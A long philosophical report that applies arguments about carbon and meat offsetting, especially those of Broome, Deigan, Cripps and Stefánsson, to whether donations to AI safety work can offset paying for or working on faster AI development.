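# Carbon and Meat Offsets as Models for Offsetting AI Acceleration

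## What offsetting is and what it claims to achieve

Offsetting is the practice of making up for a harmful act with a separate, beneficial act that does at least as much good as the first did harm. *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, describes Nikita, who wants to fly from London to Thailand for a holiday. She worries about the emissions, so she pays an organisation to plant enough extra trees to capture the same quantity of greenhouse gas. *Moral Offsetting*, by Foerster, describes Jeff, who gave up meat out of concern for animals. He estimates that a year of eating meat harms animals as much as a $200 donation to animal charities would help them. He would rather pay than abstain, so he eats meat and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would.

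The third person is a real customer of the AI company OpenAI, who explains in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* their decision to match two years of subscription fees, $480, with donations to two organisations that work on the dangers of AI. Someone who works for an AI company could reason the same way about their salary. About half the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already take part in a scheme that matches their pledges to donate company shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The newspaper does not describe those pledges as offsets or say that they go to AI safety.

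### From carbon credits to AI subscriptions

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Some credits pay for removal, as when Nikita's trees take carbon out of the air. Others pay for avoided emissions, for example by helping to build a wind farm so that a coal plant burns less than it would have. Removal takes a tonne out of the air for each tonne the flyer emits, whereas avoidance leaves the flyer's tonne in the air and prevents somebody else from emitting another. The seller of an avoidance credit therefore has to estimate what that other party would have done without the payment.

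Meat offsets have no common substance to measure. The donation platform FarmKind, in *Balance their meals with your ideals*, advertises its calculator as "like carbon offsets but for diets", but the calculator has to offset harm to animals. This requires estimates of how much harm a diet causes and how much good a dollar does at a given charity. The donation needed is the harm divided by the good per dollar.

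The chain of effects is longer for AI. A subscription adds to a company's revenue, revenue helps it attract investment, and investment pays for the next, more powerful model. An employee contributes labour instead of money. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide revised in 2024, concludes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at the leading companies, including promoting products and courting investors, probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI. Faster progress leaves less time to work out how to make such systems safe. AI acceleration means any contribution, by money or work, that makes more powerful AI systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. A safety donation is money for technical research, policy work or advocacy meant to reduce the risks of AI.

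People disagree about whether accelerating AI does harm. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive could expect longer lives if superintelligence came reasonably soon, even at a high risk of catastrophe. Barnett (2026) defends acceleration in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* because he expects it to bring medical and economic gains to people alive today.

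Asking whether an offset succeeds presupposes a harm to offset. Foerster assumes without argument that eating meat is wrong, and John and colleagues assume the same of Nikita's flight. The AI case requires assuming, as this report does for the sake of argument, that acceleration does harm and that each subscriber or employee adds a little to it.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that a donation "offsets" an act may mean that the two together have a net effect of zero, that the donation makes the act permissible, or only that a person who will do the act anyway does better to donate than not. To distinguish these claims, let *h* be the harm of the act and *b* the benefit of the donation, both on one scale, where zero is the state of the world if the person does neither.

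| | No donation | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | *b* |
| Act | −*h* | *b* − *h* |

The net effect is zero or better when *b* is at least as large as *h*. Whether this holds depends on the facts and on the choice of scale, because someone has to estimate both quantities and put them in the same units.

The claim that donating is better than not donating is much weaker. It compares only the two entries in the bottom row, and *b* − *h* is greater than −*h* whenever *b* is above zero, so any donation that does some good satisfies it, however large the harm.

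Neither of these shows that the act is permissible. The table contains a better entry than *b* − *h*, which is *b*, because Nikita could stay at home and pay for the trees anyway. Foerster and John and colleagues both observe that the act is therefore usually wrong under a moral theory that requires the best available outcome, however large the donation. The answer is different under a version of the theory that considers only what the person would actually do. Jeff would not give the extra $200 if he stayed off meat, so his realistic alternative is 0, and *b* − *h* is no worse than that if his sums are right. Philosophers call the stricter version possibilism and the more lenient one actualism, and some consider this leniency a reason to reject actualism. Under other moral theories, it also matters who is harmed and who benefits, which the table does not record.

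The claim about permissibility is also ambiguous. Foerster distinguishes offsetting an act's wrongness from offsetting its blameworthiness. If Jeff's donation removes the wrongness, he does nothing wrong when he eats meat. If it removes only the blameworthiness, he may still act wrongly each time, but he ends up no worse a person overall than if he had neither eaten the meat nor donated. Someone could consistently accept the claim about blame and reject the one about wrongness.

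These differences came up when *Using a diet offset calculator to encourage effective giving for farmed animals* (Alexander and Norman, 2025) presented FarmKind's calculator. A reader objected that eating meat is not the kind of act that a donation can offset. FarmKind replied that it uses "offset" in a quantitative sense, to mean an amount of good comparable in size to the harm of a diet. It said reasonable people can disagree about whether the donor is then morally equal to a vegetarian. It was confident only that eating meat and donating is better than eating meat and not donating.

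That defence works for people who will eat meat either way, and FarmKind believes nearly all its users are such people. Jeff, however, had stopped eating meat and started again because he could pay to offset it. His plan to donate is part of why the harm happens, so the fair comparison for him is with abstaining, and he needs the claim about permissibility to be true.

The same distinction applies to AI customers and employees. The ChatGPT subscriber defends the gifts mainly as much better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing, and admits having no principled reason to match the fee dollar for dollar. That modest claim is hard to fault, provided the gifts do some good. An engineer who would refuse a job at an AI company if she didn't think her donations would make up for it is in Jeff's position, and for her it is not enough that donating the money is better than keeping it.

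### The dropped brick

Who benefits from a donation may matter as much as its size. John and colleagues sort offsets by who benefits, using the example of a man called Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot.

Suppose he catches the brick before it lands, and was certain all along that he would. This is *harm prevention*, in which the second act stops the first from harming anyone. Most moral theories can accept it, since Gemma has nothing to complain about.

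Now suppose that the brick lands and breaks a bone in Gemma's foot. Hiroki pays her hospital bills, helps her around the house and perhaps gives her some cash. This is a *compensatory offset*, which benefits the person the act harmed. John and colleagues hold that he has still wronged her, however much he pays. They concede that the line between compensation and harm prevention is a little blurred, because paying for treatment that heals her foot faster prevents part of the harm.

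Hiroki might instead do nothing for Gemma and give to Steel Toes International, an invented charity that protects bricklayers' feet. John and colleagues call this offset *non-compensatory*, because it benefits people other than Gemma, the victim, and *on-target*, because it prevents a similar harm. A gift to UNICEF, the United Nations fund for children, would be non-compensatory and *off-target*, because it would help other people with a different kind of misfortune.

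In practice, people offset a harm by addressing the same kind of harm. Flyers pay to reduce carbon and meat eaters pay to help animals, and John and colleagues know of no popular practice called offsetting that addresses a different kind of harm. It is less clear why the kind of harm should matter. Preventing a broken foot in another town does no more for Gemma's foot than preventing a case of malaria. John and colleagues suggest that matching the harm is valuable mostly as a signal, because people who cause a certain kind of harm have a duty to show others that they oppose it. Foerster leaves open whether Jeff could offset his meat eating by donating to an anti-malaria charity.

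### What Hiroki owes, and what a flyer risks

Hiroki owed it to Gemma in particular not to break her foot, so she has a complaint against him that nobody else has. The philosopher John Broome's distinction between duties of justice and duties of goodness helps to explain this. A duty of justice, such as the duty not to harm, is owed to particular people, and a larger benefit to others does not cancel it. A duty of goodness is a duty to make the world better, and is owed to no one in particular. If Hiroki's gift to Steel Toes saves ten feet, he has done well by his duty of goodness but has still failed in his duty of justice to Gemma. Broome holds that people who fully offset their emissions do no injustice by emitting, because their emissions then do no harm.

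Arguments about emissions, and about AI, deal in risks because the harm from a flight is harder to observe than a broken foot. The *expected harm* of an act is the sum of the harms it might do, each multiplied by its probability. John and colleagues put the expected harm of Nikita's return flight at 0.0009 deaths this century, or about two weeks of life. Their estimate is rough, since the inputs they list (19,063 kilometres of travel, a tonne of carbon dioxide for every 3,077 kilometres, and 0.000226 deaths per tonne) multiply to about 0.0014. On either figure, the expected harm is roughly one death for every thousand such trips.

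Expected harm is a total across people, so it leaves out how much risk each person bears. Philosophers use the word *prospect* for the chances of good and bad outcomes that a person faces, given what anyone can know beforehand. If an act raises Ann's risk of death by one in a thousand and a donation lowers Ben's risk by the same amount, the expected number of deaths is unchanged. But Ann's prospect is worse, and she can reasonably ask why Ben's safety should make up for her danger. If the donation instead lowers Ann's own risk by one in a thousand, nobody's prospect is worse.

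Even then, equal prospects do not guarantee equal outcomes. If an act adds a small risk of death for everyone in a large crowd, and a donation removes an equal risk from each of them, everyone's prospects are unchanged. Yet the act may kill one person while the donation saves another. Whether the person who dies has a complaint depends on whether justice concerns the risks that people impose or the harms that follow.

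### Why Foerster keeps carbon apart

John and colleagues count catching the brick as an offset. Foerster uses "moral offsetting" more narrowly, for cases that meet three conditions: the bad act still does harm when the good act accompanies it, the person can do the good act without the bad one, and the person does the good act for the sake of offsetting.

Each condition rules out some cases. A parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and later picks her up has not offset anything. Leaving her there would have been wrong, but picking her up means that no harm occurs. A rescuer who can reach five trapped people only by stepping on a bystander's foot has not offset the sore foot either, because the rescuer could not have done the good without the bad. The condition about motive matters mainly for blame, because a person who gives to charity for other reasons has not tried to make up for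 anything.

A carbon offset that works does not meet the condition about harm, so it is not a moral offset. Many readers had taken Foerster's paper to say the opposite, and he corrected them in a post on his blog Vacchablogga, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019). He argued that carbon emissions do harm only by contributing to climate change, and that someone whose offsets bring net emissions to zero has not contributed. He compared the flyer to the driver of a car with bad brakes. Driving the car would be wrong because it is likely to hurt someone, but once the brakes are fixed the trip is permissible, and there is no injury for the repair to outweigh. Jeff's $200, by contrast, does nothing for the animals he eats.

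If Foerster is right, a successful carbon offset leaves no victim, whereas paying to make up for infidelity or child abuse leaves the victim exactly as badly off. Critics who compare the two therefore cannot infer that a flyer's payment for offsets is just as worthless. This reply depends on facts about the atmosphere, and John and colleagues disagree with Foerster about them. They argue that emitting gas in one place and removing it in another change the weather in different ways, so offsetting harms some people and spares others.

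A safety donation could fall on either side of Foerster's line. Money that lowers the risk of the same catastrophe, for the same people, that a subscription made more likely would resemble repairing the brakes. Money that reduces some other danger from AI would leave the added risk in place and do good elsewhere, as Jeff's does.

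## Broome's argument that offsetting meets a duty of justice

In his book *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome argues that people in rich countries have a duty to bring their net emissions down to zero, and that they can fulfil it by buying offsets. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, a lecture from the same year, made the case more briefly. It has three premises and a conclusion:

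1. People in rich countries who emit greenhouse gas for their own benefit harm others.
2. Harming others in this way is an injustice.
3. People who fully offset their emissions do no harm by emitting.
4. Therefore, people who fully offset their emissions do no injustice by emitting.

The conclusion also depends on assuming that emitting is unjust only because of the harm it does. Few people would dispute that about carbon dioxide, but the equivalent assumption about AI is less secure. An engineer might think it wrong to work for a reckless company even if her work made no model arrive sooner, and offsetting would not address that concern.

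Broome no longer holds the view he defended in 2012, according to personal communication reported in Elson's *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (2024). His current view is closer to Elson's, that offsets probably shift harm from some people to others but that this need not be unjust. The difficulty for the 2012 argument comes from the chaotic behaviour of the weather, which Broome later stressed. The argument is still the simplest account of how an offset could satisfy a duty not to harm, and most of his critics start from it.

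### The harm one person does

David Frame, of Victoria University in New Zealand, calculated that an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a lifetime. That is enough to warm the atmosphere by about half a billionth of a degree. Using World Health Organization forecasts of deaths from climate change, Broome estimated that these emissions shorten other people's lives by some months in total, or a day or two for each year of emissions. *On Climate Matters* (Cripps 2016) reports that in the book Broome put the loss at more than six months of healthy life. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?* (Lawford-Smith 2016) gives Broome's estimate of the damage in money as $19,000 to $65,000.

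Broome meant his figures to show only the order of magnitude, and even that is in doubt. At the rate of deaths per tonne that John and colleagues use for Nikita's flight, 800 tonnes would cause about 0.18 deaths, or seven to eight years of lost life. That is more than ten times Broome's figure, but the harm is serious on either estimate.

Cripps accepts the six months for the sake of argument but doubts that they amount to an ordinary injustice, because the loss is spread across so many victims that each loses a minute fraction of a second. Broome had argued in the book that each victim suffers minuscule harms from billions of emitters, and that some victims die of them, so minuscule harms must add up to serious ones. Cripps replies that this confuses two sums. The harms that all emitters do to one victim add up to a serious harm to that victim, but the harms that one emitter does to all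 victims add up to six months without that emitter seriously harming any single person.

In *A Reply To My Critics*, Broome (2016) answered that the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity, so each person's emissions cause some of it. Cripps had already granted that each emitter makes some difference. Proportionality does not settle whether harm spread so thinly breaks the rule against harming people.

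The harm from AI acceleration is distributed differently. Suppose, for illustration, that one subscription added one chance in a trillion to the probability of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The expected harm would be 0.008 deaths, about nine times John and colleagues' figure for Nikita's flight. Cripps's complaint has less force here, because the subscriber would expose each person to an unnoticeably small extra chance of death, rather than a tiny harm.

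### Why Broome calls it unjust

Not every harm is an injustice. For example, people may harm an attacker in self-defence. Broome admits that he cannot say exactly where the boundary lies, but he lists seven features of emissions that together, he thinks, make them unjust. The harm results from something people do, not from a failure to help. It is serious. People do it knowingly, they do not compensate the victims, and most of them do it for their own benefit. The victims do not harm them to the same degree in return. The emitters could easily avoid causing the harm.

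The point about harm in return explains why Broome calls only the emissions of the rich unjust. Drivers in a traffic jam delay one another, and nobody thinks each does the others an injustice. The harm of climate change runs mostly in one direction, from rich people alive now to today's poor and people born later.

Most of the seven features also apply to someone who pays for AI, or works on it, while believing that doing so causes harm. She acts knowingly and for her own benefit. But people who pay for AI expose one another to the same danger, much as drivers delay one another, so on Broome's reasoning they may not be treating each other unjustly. People who neither use AI nor profit from it have a stronger complaint, as the poor do about the emissions of the rich.

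AI customers can also avoid the harm more easily than emitters can. Broome tells people to take the easy steps first, such as wasting less energy, and to offset the rest, because almost everything a person buys took fossil fuel to produce. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, argues that if emitting and offsetting is not equivalent to not emitting, the duty to reach zero must be replaced by a duty to do one's best, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. An AI subscriber can cancel, so if her offset fails, she cannot claim that she had no alternative.

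Broome makes an exception for altruists. In a passage from the book that Lawford-Smith quotes, he allows that someone who devotes all her resources to doing good has a good case for not offsetting, because she does not herself benefit from her emissions and the good that comes of them is much greater than the harm. An engineer at an AI company could claim this exception if she gave away everything beyond her basic needs, but not if she gave away a tenth of her salary and spent the rest on herself.

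Many victims of climate change are not yet born, which raises the non-identity problem. Broome imagines Sarah, who will live 150 years from now in a damaged climate. If the present generation had cut its emissions, people would have led different lives and conceived their children at different times, so Sarah would never have existed. She cannot claim a right to a better life that nobody could have given her. Broome concludes that a whole generation's emissions do her no injustice, although they make the world worse. He thinks one person's emissions affect the identity of far fewer people, so this argument does little to excuse an individual. It would excuse an AI customer even less if the catastrophe she fears would strike people already alive.

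### A poor way to do good

Broome thinks there are better ways to improve the world than offsetting. By his estimate, a rich person could offset all her emissions for a few hundred dollars a year, and this would add a day or two to other people's lives. The same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and add years or decades to their life. If goodness were all that mattered, she should carry on emitting and send the money to a tuberculosis charity.

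Broome argues that people should offset their emissions even if the money could do more good elsewhere, because the duty not to harm is a duty of justice. He gives the example of a surgeon who kills a visitor to the hospital and uses her organs to save five patients. The surgeon improves the world but still acts wrongly. Broome thinks people similarly owe offsetting to those their emissions would otherwise harm.

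The surgeon example counts against defending a safety donation by the amount of good it does. Someone who thinks AI safety is the best use of charitable money has a reason to fund it whether or not she subscribes to an AI service. To meet a duty of justice, the donation has to ensure that her conduct harms nobody, as Broome claims a carbon offset does.

Lawford-Smith thinks Broome's conclusion doesn't follow because there are too many duties of justice. Phones contain minerals from conflict zones, clothes come from sweatshops, and a person who tried to avoid every such injustice might have to leave her job and sacrifice friendships. Lawford-Smith argues that morality can't require that much, and that at most it can require people to minimise injustice up to some limit on personal sacrifice. A person might do better to focus on sweatshops than on carbon. Offsetting is then a *pro tanto* duty,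 which other duties may outweigh.

In his reply, Broome said that each tonne does far more harm than it costs the emitter to avoid, so very few rich people have any excuse. His 2012 figures partly support this. He put the damage from 800 tonnes at $19,000 to $65,000, or $24 to $81 a tonne, and the price of an offset at about $10. These figures show that offsetting is cheap relative to the harm, but not that it outranks every other duty of justice a person could fulfil for the same money. An AI customer would need similar figures for a year's subscription to claim even that her offset was cheap.

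### Tonnes instead of compensation

Broome considers whether emitters could pay their victims instead of offsetting. The sums look small, since the economist William Nordhaus calculated that $7.40, invested at 5.5 per cent a year, would cover the future harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. But an emitter cannot pay every victim, because each emitter harms a large fraction of the world's population over a long period. Also, nobody knows reliably how much harm a tonne does.

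An offset avoids both problems. If a person adds a tonne and subtracts a tonne, she does not need to know who would have suffered or how badly. She only needs to count tonnes, and can buy extra offsets in case she has miscounted. Broome concludes that offsetting is a way to avoid doing harm rather than a kind of compensation for it.

This is one of the most attractive parts of Broome's argument, but it does not apply to AI offsets, because a subscriber has no unit of acceleration to add and subtract. She must estimate how much harm her subscription does and how much a donation prevents, which is the calculation Broome wanted emitters to avoid.

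### Does an offset prevent the harm?

Other philosophers have described offsetting in similar terms. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), William MacAskill contrasts carbon offsets with paying to make up for adultery. He says that effective carbon offsetting means "preventing anyone being harmed by your emissions in the first place" (quoted in Deigan 2021, *Offsetting Harm*). When Lawford-Smith sets out Broome's view, she writes that an offset can neutralise the harmful effects of emissions, and she does not dispute this part of his argument.

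Deigan agrees that people may sometimes offset a harm, but denies that offsetting prevents it. He imagines that B has a machine that will soon give C a mildly painful zap. The machine has a scale holding seven one-pound weights, and the more weight on the scale, the more the zap will hurt. A, a bystander, can remove a weight only by adding another or paying a large fee. If A only adds a red weight, the zap hurts more and A has wronged C. If A also removes a blue one, the scale still holds seven pounds, and Deigan judges that C has no more complaint than if A had walked past.

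But the red weight is still on the scale after the blue one is removed, and it still makes the zap worse. Deigan compares a person who unloads a gun before pulling the trigger. If she unloads her own gun, she prevents her shot from harming anyone. Unloading somebody else's may prevent a different shooting, but her own bullet still does its damage. A carbon offset is like unloading somebody else's gun, because it does nothing to the person's own emissions. Deigan points out that Broome concedes in the book that the emitted molecules will do damage even when a person has fully offset them.

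The point is clearer if A takes off the blue weight first, leaving six pounds, and then adds the red one. Someone who finds six pounds on a scale and adds a seventh plainly harms C. The two cases can be physically identical from the moment the seventh pound lands until the zap, so if one addition makes the zap worse, the other does too.

If Deigan is right, the premise that full offsetters do no harm by emitting is false as stated. Greenpeace had objected that nothing can stop a tonne of emitted carbon dioxide from changing the climate. Broome replied that if a person subtracts another tonne at the same time, her actions together do not change the climate, and he inferred that the tonne she emits does not change it either. Deigan's red weight is a counterexample to that inference, but not to the claim about her actions together.

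### A different rule against harming

Anyone who gives up the idea that offsets prevent harm needs another explanation of why offsetting is sometimes permissible. The usual exceptions to the rule against harming do not help. A doctor may amputate a leg without the patient's permission if that is the only way to save the patient's life, because the benefit is large and requires the harm. When A swaps a red weight for a blue one, the only benefit is that A prefers blue. A could also have paid the fee to remove the blue weight without adding the red one, and C has not consented.

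Deigan concludes that the rule against doing harm is wrong and proposes replacing it with a rule against making a net contribution to a harm. Someone who adds two pounds to the scale and removes one breaks this rule, but someone who adds one and removes one does not. Ordinary violence is still wrong, since a person who punches someone contributes all of the harm.

Broome's conclusion still follows if both of his premises are about net contributions. The first would then be that an emitter does an injustice if she makes a net contribution to a harm, and the second that a person who fully offsets makes no net contribution. These premises avoid the red weight problem, but they restrict what counts as an offset.

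In Deigan's account, the increase and the decrease must affect the same harm. Suppose A stops B from zapping C and then zaps C at the same voltage. C is no worse off, but A has wronged C, because A caused all the pain C felt. Offsetting is possible only when a harm will occur whatever the agent does and its severity depends on some quantity. The agent must raise that quantity and lower it by at least as much before the harm occurs. Deigan also argues that people should not trade one aspect of a harm for another. If the weight on one scale set the zap's strength and the weight on a second set its length, A should not move weights between them without C's consent, even if the total pain stayed the same.

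Deigan admits that he has no full explanation of why these restrictions hold. A's swap leaves C exactly as well off as if A had done nothing, but this does not explain why the swap is permissible, because it is also true when A stops B's zap and delivers an identical one. The new rule fits Deigan's judgements about the cases better than the old one does, but anyone who does not share those judgements has little reason to adopt it.

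Applying Deigan's rule to AI requires deciding what a subscription raises. If it raises the pace of development, safety research offsets nothing, because it doesn't change that pace. If it raises the danger from powerful systems that nobody knows how to control, research could lower that danger. The rule is about how bad a harm is, so it would also have to cover how likely a harm is.

Another of his examples suggests that an offset need not remove what the agent added. B has poisoned a well, and A adds another 10 milligrams of poison along with an enzyme that neutralises at least 10, so C's headache is no worse. Deigan supposes that A gets $1,000 for adding the poison and must pay $950 for the enzyme. A's position is then close to that of an engineer at an AI company who donates some of her salary to safety research.

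Her donation would have to work as reliably as the enzyme, though, and before the harm occurs, just as the enzyme must act before C drinks. Acceleration leaves less time, so research that would have finished soon enough may now finish too late. The research must also address the danger that she increased. If her work makes AI systems more likely to escape human control, a donation that makes them harder for criminals to misuse does not seem to meet Deigan's condition, even if it saves as many lives.

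### From wind farms to research and adaptation

Broome recommends what he calls preventive offsets, which fund projects that avoid emissions, such as wind farms or efficient cooking stoves. Deigan is somewhat sceptical that these count as offsets. Cripps assumes they do, and argues that anyone who accepts them has no principled reason to exclude three other methods.

If a person may pay for others to use green technology, she may also fund research that makes more of it available. If she may pay others to emit less, she may also persuade them to, or campaign for policies that make everyone emit less. And since emissions are wrong because they harm people, she might pay to protect people from the effects of warming, an approach known in climate policy as *adaptation*.

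Cripps draws an analogy with a person who wants to throw loud parties on Friday nights next door to a neighbour who hates noise. She could give up the parties, pay the students on the neighbour's other side to cancel their even louder Saturday parties, which corresponds to a preventive offset, or soundproof her walls, which corresponds to adaptation. Cripps finds soundproofing, if anything, less dubious than paying the students.

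Cripps claims only that these methods might satisfy a duty of justice if preventive offsets do. A reader who finds the longer list absurd could take that as a reason to reject preventive offsets too, although she says this is not her aim.

An obvious objection is that the additional methods are too uncertain. Cripps discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's example of a man called Wayne, who repeatedly cheats on his wife and so exposes her to disease. Wayne tries to justify himself by investing a few dollars in a company that hopes to cure HIV. The company may never find a cure, and any cure may come too late for his wife.

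Cripps answers that preventive offsets are uncertain as well. A wind farm may fail to displace any coal, and Broome himself advises buying more offsets than the calculation requires. She thinks uncertainty is a matter of degree, and that the less reliable people's chosen method is, the more they should overestimate how much offsetting they need. She admits that this could become very costly.

Buying more of an uncertain offset also does not guarantee that the harm is cancelled. Suppose one grant to researchers has a one in ten chance of cancelling the harm a person does. Ten such grants, if they succeed or fail independently, will cancel it once on average, but there is still a 35 per cent chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) that none of them works. Ten grants can satisfy someone who wants only to do as much expected good as harm, but someone who owes it to particular people not to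 harm them has more reason to worry about the chance that all ten fail.

The other main objection is that the methods may protect the wrong people. Cripps thinks this is no worse a problem for green research and campaigning than for a wind farm, since all of them lower emissions. Someone who gave a talk that persuaded twenty commuters to cycle, and then flew to the south of France, might have cut more emissions than she caused that day. Adaptation is harder to justify, because a flood defence protects the people who live behind it, while the flyer's emissions may harm people elsewhere. Cripps responds that preventive offsets also leave some victims unprotected, because the reductions come late or are too small, but she concedes that her answer may be inadequate without a broader change to Broome's theory.

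### What follows for safety donations

AI safety research is more like climate adaptation than green technology research. A cheaper solar panel lowers emissions, but a better method of detecting deception in an AI model makes the next model less dangerous without delaying it. The case for offsetting AI acceleration through safety research therefore depends on adaptation, the most contested of Cripps's three additions. A donation to a campaign to slow AI development corresponds to another of her additions, campaigning for climate policy, since it would undo some acceleration if the campaign succeeded.

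Broome's reply to Cripps may give a reason to limit what counts as an offset. In a sentence Deigan quotes, Broome says that a person who emits in one place and prevents an equal amount of emissions elsewhere does no harm, because she does not change the global concentration of greenhouse gas. By that test, research and campaigning can count if they prevent enough emissions, but adaptation cannot. Under the same test, an AI subscriber could offset by paying another customer to cancel, or by funding a campaign that delayed the next model by as much as her fees had advanced it. Safety research would not count, however effective it was.

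Her gift to researchers would then be like the gift to the tuberculosis charity. It might do far more good than her subscription does harm without removing the injustice. Baras similarly says that Broome's argument does not cover schemes that offset carbon by providing some other environmental benefit, because the argument depends on the net effect on the atmosphere. The subscriber could still say that giving is better than not giving, but she could not use Broome's argument to show that her subscription is just.

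The concentration of a gas seems to matter morally only through the harm it does. Similarly, the party-goer can respect her neighbour by soundproofing, even though the music is as loud as before. Counting tonnes is much more practical than other methods because nobody has to estimate the harm. That is a reason to demand better evidence from those methods, but not to exclude them on principle. Cripps's widening seems right to that extent.

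If Broome's argument is right, a safety donation can in principle satisfy a duty of justice, but only if it reduces the danger to the people the subscriber endangered by at least as much as she increased it, and does so before the danger materialises. The soundproofer can check that her walls block the noise before she holds her first party. A donor to safety research is, for now, more like Wayne, who puts a few dollars into a company that hopes to find a cure, and she would have to give more to make up for that uncertainty.

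Cripps also has a more radical reason for widening the list, which does not depend on preventive offsets. She argues that if emissions do serious harm only in combination, the injustice is collective, and a person's main duty may be to help bring about collective action instead of cancelling her own share. She thinks this may be a more appropriate response than cutting one's own emissions to zero. An AI customer who accepted this view would have a reason to support regulation or an agreement between companies to slow down, but she could not calculate what she owed from her subscription fees. If she could do a lot to bring about such an agreement, her duty might require far more than making up for the harm done by her own subscription, and cancelling the subscription would not release her from it.

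## Whether the people put at risk are the people protected

Broome argued in 2012 that a person who adds a tonne of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and removes a tonne harms nobody, because the level is what it would have been anyway. His later work makes this hard to believe. *Against Denialism* (Broome 2019) answers philosophers who deny that one person's emissions do any harm, and argues that such emissions certainly do expected harm. In a passage that John and colleagues quote, Broome says the atmosphere is so unstable that a Sunday drive will lead to quite different weather in fifty years. Typhoons will form at different times and places and cholera will break out among different people, so some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will be spared.

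A tree planted to offset a drive also changes the weather, and there is no reason to expect it to return each typhoon to where it would have been without the drive. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, argues that Broome's reply to the deniers is in tension with his own defence of offsetting.

### Different storms, different victims

John and colleagues' inputs imply that Nikita is responsible for about 6.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which cause 0.0014 expected deaths, or about three weeks of lost life. They give a lower figure by mistake, but this does not affect their argument, which is about who dies rather than how many.

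The argument starts from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's finding that small errors in a description of the weather tend to double in about three days. At that rate, a disturbance grows about a thousandfold in a month. The flap of a butterfly's wings is too weak to start this process, because the air's viscosity damps it. John and colleagues cite more recent atmospheric physics to argue that moving several kilograms of carbon dioxide is enough to start it.

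Suppose Nikita flies to Thailand in May, and in June new trees in the Congo Basin start to absorb as much carbon dioxide as her flight released. The flight sets off one series of changes in the weather, and the trees set off another that does not reverse the first. Decades later, some people lose their homes or their lives in storms that would otherwise have missed them, and the trees have done nothing for those people. Nikita's offset is like giving to Steel Toes International in the brick example, rather than catching the brick.

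John and colleagues argue that Nikita can harm someone even by an indirect and unpredictable route. They imagine a machine whose countless parts interact in ways nobody can follow. Pressing its button kills a random person in a nearby town, and whoever presses it clearly harms the victim. If people could not do harm through causes this hard to trace, nobody could do harm by emitting in the first place.

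Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. A person's emissions might cause a particular storm that injures someone, and her offset cannot prevent that storm. It may instead prevent a different storm that would have injured somebody else. Offsetting before emitting does not solve this problem. Stefánsson imagines a precocious baby who offsets a lifetime of emissions in advance and goes for a drive twenty years later. The drive may still cause a storm, and its victims are unlikely to be the people whom the early offset protected.

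Stefánsson allows for exceptions. Suppose a driver pays a neighbour to stay at home, then drives the same circuit the neighbour was about to drive, in a similar car and at the same speed. Any harm the payment prevents may then be the same harm that the driver would have caused. Ordinary offsets don't work this way, so Stefánsson concludes that they do not satisfy a duty owed to each person not to harm that person.

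John and colleagues mention another exception, from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. If two wrongdoers can each compensate the other's victim more efficiently than their own, they may have to do so. Both victims are then compensated, unlike the victims of Nikita's storms.

### Shaking the bag

Barry and Cullity granted in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2021) that offsetting changes who suffers. They claimed only that a person who emits can avoid imposing any risk by paying for enough carbon to be removed. Stefánsson objected, and their reply, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, defends the claim with a lottery example.

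Barry and Cullity compare emitting and offsetting to shaking a bag of lottery balls. In their example, one person must suffer a harm, and a ball drawn from the bag decides who. Each of a hundred people has one ball. Shaking the bag just before the draw has a 99 per cent chance of changing who suffers, but each person's chance of suffering the harm stays at one in a hundred. Barry and Cullity conclude that the shake imposes no risk on anyone, and that the same is true of emitting and offsetting.

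Barry and Cullity give a second example, in which people upstream go boating and their motors discharge a toxin that may harm the town downstream. Meg takes out her motorboat and runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as she adds. Peg rows, and her oars stir the water, so she too may change who swallows the toxin, but nobody would accuse her of endangering the town. Barry and Cullity think Meg is no more guilty of endangering it than Peg is.

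They accuse Stefánsson of confusing two meanings of the sentence "my actions make it more likely that some people will be harmed". It can mean that someone or other will probably be harmed who otherwise would not have been, or that particular people are now more likely to be harmed. Only the first is true of shaking the bag. They argue that complaints of recklessness are about the second.

The chances that matter here are those supported by the available evidence. A man who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if an expert with perfect information might have known that the bullet would miss everyone, because he had no such information. The same standard applies to Nikita, who has no evidence that her flight and her trees together are worse for any particular person.

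The reply fails if the people endangered and the people protected belong to different groups. Barry and Cullity illustrate this with a case they call Two Rivers. Greg goes boating on Meg's river but runs his extractor in another river, with another town downstream. The total amount of toxin is the same as if he had stayed at home, but people in the first town are now more likely to fall ill, and he cannot justify that to them by pointing to the lower risk in the second town. Stefánsson thinks that emitting and offsetting is often like this. Barry and Cullity think that emitting and offsetting affect the same group, the whole world, because nobody can name a group that the flight endangers more than the trees protect it.

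Stefánsson also has to explain why going for a walk is innocent, since it too might disturb the weather. He answers that we should be more confident that emitting and offsetting harms someone than that a walk does. Barry and Cullity point out that someone who shakes a bag of a hundred balls can be very confident of changing who the victim is. Pushing the button at a pedestrian crossing also alters many drivers' journeys and so, in the long run, who is hurt in accidents. They leave open whether such acts can be criticized, and claim only that exposing people to extra danger is different and more serious.

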